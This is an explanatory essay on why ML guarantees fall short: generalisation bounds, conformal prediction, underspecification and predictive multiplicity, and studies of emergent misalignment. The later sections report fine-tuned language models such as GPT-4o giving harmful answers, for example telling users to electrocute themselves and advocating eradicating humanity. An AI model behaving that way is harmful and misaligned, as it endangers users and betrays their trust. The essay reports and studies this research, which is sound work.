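For one model chosen in advance, the chance that its average error on n random examples is more than ε below its true average error is at most e^(−2nε²). For N such models, the chance that this happens to at least one of them is at most N × e^(−2nε²). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for ε gives the square root.

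With a million candidates, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.029. A model that gets 5% of its training examples wrong will get at most 7.9% of new cases wrong, unless the training sample was among the 5% for which the bound can fail. With a single candidate, the allowance would be 1.2 percentage points instead of 2.9, so a much longer list of candidates adds fairly little to it. The bound also holds whichever candidate training picks, so it requires neither a convex loss nor a unique solution.

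However, the bound limits only the average error. Suppose 5% of patients have a certain disease, and the model is wrong about all of them and 3% of everyone else. Its overall error is 7.85%, which the bound allows. The theorem also stops applying if new patients come from a different source, such as another hospital.

### Bounds for large networks

For a large network, the list of candidates is usually so long that this formula is useless. If a network has a million weights with 16 possible values each, ln N is about 2.8 million. With a million training examples, the square root is 1.18, so the bound allows an error above 100%, which researchers call a vacuous bound.

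*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) describes a decades-old remedy. One assigns each candidate h a weight P(h) before seeing the data, with the weights summing to at most 1, and replaces ln N with ln(1/P(h)). Equal weights of 1/N give the simple formula again. If models with short descriptions get more weight, ln(1/P(h)) is roughly 0.69 times the number of bits in the file that stores the model. With a million training examples, the allowance is 5.3 percentage points for a network that fits into a kilobyte and a vacuous 167 for one that needs a megabyte.

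Language models can do better because they often have many more training tokens than parameters. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) studied Pythia models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. In a typical case, its theorem allows the loss to rise by 1.8 from a training loss of about 2. A loss of 3.8 corresponds to a typical probability of 2.2% for the right token, compared with 0.002% for random guessing among 50,000 tokens.

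The guarantee applies to a version of the model with rounded weights, whose predictions the researchers mix with a little random guessing. It also keeps the contexts from the training data fixed and redraws only the token that follows, so it doesn't cover a new prompt or a whole answer. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) similarly notes that a bound for Meta's LLaMA 2 holds for a version with two bits per weight and may not hold for the original.

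*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) derives a bound from a model's parts, measuring complexity by the sparse autoencoder features the model uses instead of by its weights. For GPT-2 Small, the bound on loss is 14.84 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for random guessing. This guarantees that the model typically gives the right token 1.7 times the probability that guessing would, while the measured loss of 7.37 bits corresponds to about 300 times. The bound for the larger Gemma-2B is further below random guessing, at 13.60 bits compared with 17.97, but it is still an average over tokens.

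### A range around each prediction

Conformal prediction seems closer to what a patient needs, because it attaches a range to every prediction. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe a simple version, which the exam model can illustrate:

1. Train the model on part of the data. Here it predicts 42 + 9 × hours.
2. Apply it to students whom training did not use, and list how far each prediction misses. Suppose nine students give misses of 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 15 marks.
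3. Choose how often the range should contain the true mark, say 80%. Multiply this by the number of students plus one, which gives 0.8 × 10 = 8, and take the 8th smallest miss. It is 8 marks.
4. Add and subtract this number for each new prediction. A student who studies for 3 hours gets a range of 61 to 77.

If the new student comes from the same population as the nine, the new student's miss is equally likely to hold any rank among the ten, so it has at least an 80% chance of being among the eight smallest. This doesn't depend on how the model works or whether training found the best solution, though a bad model gets a wide range. For a 95% range, the teacher needs at least 19 students instead of nine.

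Few developers of medical models had adopted such methods when *Trust me if you can* (Lenhof, Eckhart and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 36 methods that predict how cancers respond to drugs. The review distinguishes interpretability from reliability, which it defines as how far one can trust a prediction for a single new case. Of the papers reviewed, 22 addressed interpretability and only two addressed reliability. One of those two used conformal prediction, and the other produced ranges without a guaranteed confidence level.

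### Why the range cannot be right for everyone

Conformal prediction doesn't quite provide reliability in that sense either, because its percentage is an average over people. Barber and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose 95% ranges are always wrong for patients under 25. If these patients make up 5% of the total and the ranges are right for everyone else, the guarantee still holds.

Ideally, each patient's range would have a 95% chance of being right given that patient's own measurements. Vladimir Vovk, and separately Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that no useful method can guarantee this for every possible distribution of the data. Wherever the inputs vary continuously, the ranges must be infinitely long on average, because no earlier patient has exactly the new patient's measurements. Without further assumptions, the outcome could jump at exactly those values, and only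 a range that includes every possible outcome is safe against that.

Weakening the guarantee does not solve the problem either. Suppose a doctor asks for 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of all patients. Ordinary ranges with 99.5% coverage across all patients achieve this. They miss at most 0.5% of patients, so even if all of those belong to one such group, they make up at most 5% of it. But these ranges are usually very wide, and Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better.

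Doctors can get around the theorem in two ways, both of which require knowledge from outside the data. They can name the groups that matter in advance and, for a yes-or-no input such as asthma, run the procedure separately for patients with and without it. They can also assume that similar patients have similar outcomes, which makes individual coverage approximately achievable with enough data. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) surveys many later attempts to improve on the average guarantee, but the theorem still holds.

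### Models that pass the same test and then differ

So far, this section has assumed that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), mostly at Google, examine what happens when new cases come from a different source. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data.

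Their simplest case is an epidemic model with two parameters, the transmission rate β and the number of days D for which a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so the early data determine only this difference. The rate is 0.2 per day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2, so the two versions fit the early data equally well. But the first predicts that 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts less than 5%.

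D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed. On ordinary test images, their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. Accuracy on the ordinary images did not predict which classifiers would do best on the pixelated ones.

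They found similar differences in other fields:

- Ten models for detecting eye disease varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test.
- A hundred language models for working out what a pronoun refers to were all 96.0 to 96.5% accurate. The correlation between their reliance on gender and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.
- A thousand linear models predicted eye pressure from genes, each using different representatives of groups of closely related genetic variants. They did about equally well on British patients, but this said little about how they would do on other patients (a rank correlation of 0.135).

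The evidence for skin-disease models was weaker, because chance could explain much of the variation between skin types. The genetic example matters most for algorithmic transparency, because it shows the duplicated-sensor problem in linear models that researchers use in practice.

Every accurate model of the pneumonia data would tend to learn the asthma rule, whereas an underspecified training procedure may produce some sound models. Developers can't identify those models with the held-out test. Fixing the seed makes training repeatable, but the choice of model is still arbitrary.

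### When retraining changes one person's result

Models with equal accuracy can also disagree about individual inputs. The 50 image classifiers have almost the same overall scores, but pairs of them gave different labels to 16% of ordinary test images on average. At least one classifier in the pair must be wrong about each of those images. On ObjectNet, a collection of images showing objects in unusual settings and positions, the average disagreement was 51%.

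D'Amour and colleagues tested a model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records. They shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Ideally, neither change should have affected the model's decisions much. Two versions of the model that differed only in their random seed each changed many of their decisions, but mostly for different patients, so whether a patient triggered a warning could depend on the seed.

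Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. Averaging many models makes the result less dependent on one seed, but D'Amour and colleagues warn that the average may do worse than one carefully chosen model, because some models generalise badly. They recommend testing directly for the behaviour an application requires and adding that requirement to training. In a preliminary experiment, a kidney model without the time of day as an input was as accurate on the standard test as one with it.

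### Narrow training with broad effects

In a later and more extreme case, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, only on insecure code. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it told users to electrocute themselves and advocated eradicating humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

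According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear in control models fine-tuned on secure code, or on insecure code with an educational purpose. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) explains that the educational version used the same vulnerable code, presented as material for a security course. The effect therefore depended on the context as well as the code, perhaps because the context implied whether the assistant meant any harm.

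Guarantees about training on coding requests don't cover questions about other subjects, because those questions come from a different source. The misaligned model could satisfy both a guarantee that fine-tuning reached the lowest possible loss and a generalisation bound showing that it will do equally well on new coding requests.

The effect can be large, but it varies greatly between models. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, excluding questions on the subject of the training data. They report each increase as a share of the largest increase possible, so a rise in deception from 60% to 80% counts as 0.5. The average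 was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Models fine-tuned on the same prompts with good answers showed almost no increase.

The extreme results call for some caution. Ministral's scores on ability tests also fell by 6.7 percentage points, so some of its bad answers may be plain mistakes. The fine-tuning method changed the attention weights in only 16 of the Qwen model's 64 layers, which may be why it had so little effect. Domingues and colleagues also trained each combination only once, so their results don't show how much the outcome depends on the random seed.

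A short test can entirely miss a change caused by fine-tuning. Across the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of 0.00 on the eight questions from the original research, but discrimination rose by 0.18 on the longer test. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

Researchers still dispute why the effect spreads. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* attributes it to a small set of directions in the model's activations that exist before fine-tuning. Removing them from the activations throughout fine-tuning lowered broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0%, and adding them to the original model raised it to as much as 45.4%. This is good evidence that these directions mediate the effect in the model tested. If this holds generally, the outcome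 depends on what a model learned before fine-tuning, and nobody can predict it from the new data and the training algorithm alone.

### Forecasting the effects of training

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule but found no strong runs that fitted the narrow task as well and stayed better aligned. They could also use the model's activations before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. The outcome of fine-tuning therefore seems less arbitrary than the differences between D'Amour's image classifiers.

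Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, measured how accurate such predictions are. A forecaster is given a model, a dataset and a type of failure, such as sycophancy, and estimates the probability that fine-tuning will make that failure significantly more common. The test used datasets and models that were not used to develop the forecasters, and these models were more capable than those used in development.

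Leading language models did little better than chance when asked directly, with AUCs from 0.48 to 0.65, and models that forecast their own behaviour did worse than chance. The best method had an AI agent search the data for harmful patterns, then combined its ratings with how often each failure usually occurs and how prone the model already was to it. It reached an AUC of 0.80, and 69.7% accuracy on a test set in which half the cases were failures.

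In the original test set, only about 22% of cases were failures. If the method correctly classifies 70% of failures and 70% of non-failures, out of 100 cases it would catch about 15 failures, miss 7 and raise 23 false alarms. That is useful for deciding which datasets to examine more closely, but it is far from a guarantee. Chen and colleagues measured failures with multiple-choice questions, which are only a proxy for what a model does in conversation. They also studied only fine-tuning on example answers.

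### Tracing an output back to its training data

Developers can look for the cause of a bad output after they notice it, instead of predicting every effect in advance. Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given output. For the exam model, one can do this by leaving out a student and retraining. The predicted mark after 4 hours is 78 with all three students, 74 without the first, 77 without the second and 86 without the third. The third student's record therefore lowers this prediction by 8 marks.

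Nobody can retrain a large network once for every example, so researchers estimate each example's effect on an output, often by calculating whether a training step on the example would raise or lower that output. The estimate concerns one particular output, unlike a bound. But developers can make it only after training the model and finding the failure, a process Chen and colleagues call slow and expensive.

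Finding the examples responsible for a behavior may not explain much either. Researchers have produced emergent misalignment with data in which every example looks harmless, so an expert could read the examples and see nothing wrong. Removing suspicious examples may also fail to fix the behavior. When Chen and colleagues filtered UltraChat, a real collection of training conversations, models trained on the filtered data usually did better on the multiple-choice questions, but an audit of the models' conversations showed little advantage over using all the data.

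### Recognising unusual inputs

Another response is to let a model decline to answer when an input is unlike its training data. Disagreement between retrained models is one possible sign of such an input. For the types of object that appear in ObjectNet, pairs of D'Amour's classifiers disagreed about 24.5% of ordinary images and 50.9% of unusual ones. If half of all images were unusual, about two thirds of the disagreements would concern unusual images, but if only 1% were unusual, about 2% of the disagreements would. Larger groups of models give a better signal, but false alarms remain a problem when unusual inputs are rare.

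None of the 36 cancer-drug methods that Lenhof and colleagues reviewed estimates whether a new case lies outside the training data. Detectors that do make this estimate offer little protection against emergent misalignment, because it can appear in answers to ordinary questions.

### Evidence on both the algorithm and the model

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's approach to machine learning, called learning assurance, covers the trained model as well as the training procedure. The agency's 2024 concept paper asks applicants to define the conditions in which a system will operate and to show that their data represent those conditions. They should provide generalisation bounds and analyse how stable the learning algorithm is, for example when the training data change slightly. They must then verify the stability and robustness of the trained model, and the system has to monitor whether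 its inputs stay within the defined conditions.

Analyzing the algorithm can reveal underspecification, tests and proofs can show what this particular trained model does, and monitoring reduces the risk that the model is used on data for which the evidence doesn't hold. Even combined, these methods don't remove the limit on individual coverage, but engineers often know enough about the physics of flight to justify assumptions that the data alone can't support.

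The approach depends on listing the operating conditions. For a camera system that recognises runways, engineers can specify the weather, the light and the angle of approach. Chatbot developers can't list everything people will ask in the same way. The model fine-tuned on insecure code went wrong on questions that a list made for a coding assistant would probably have left out.
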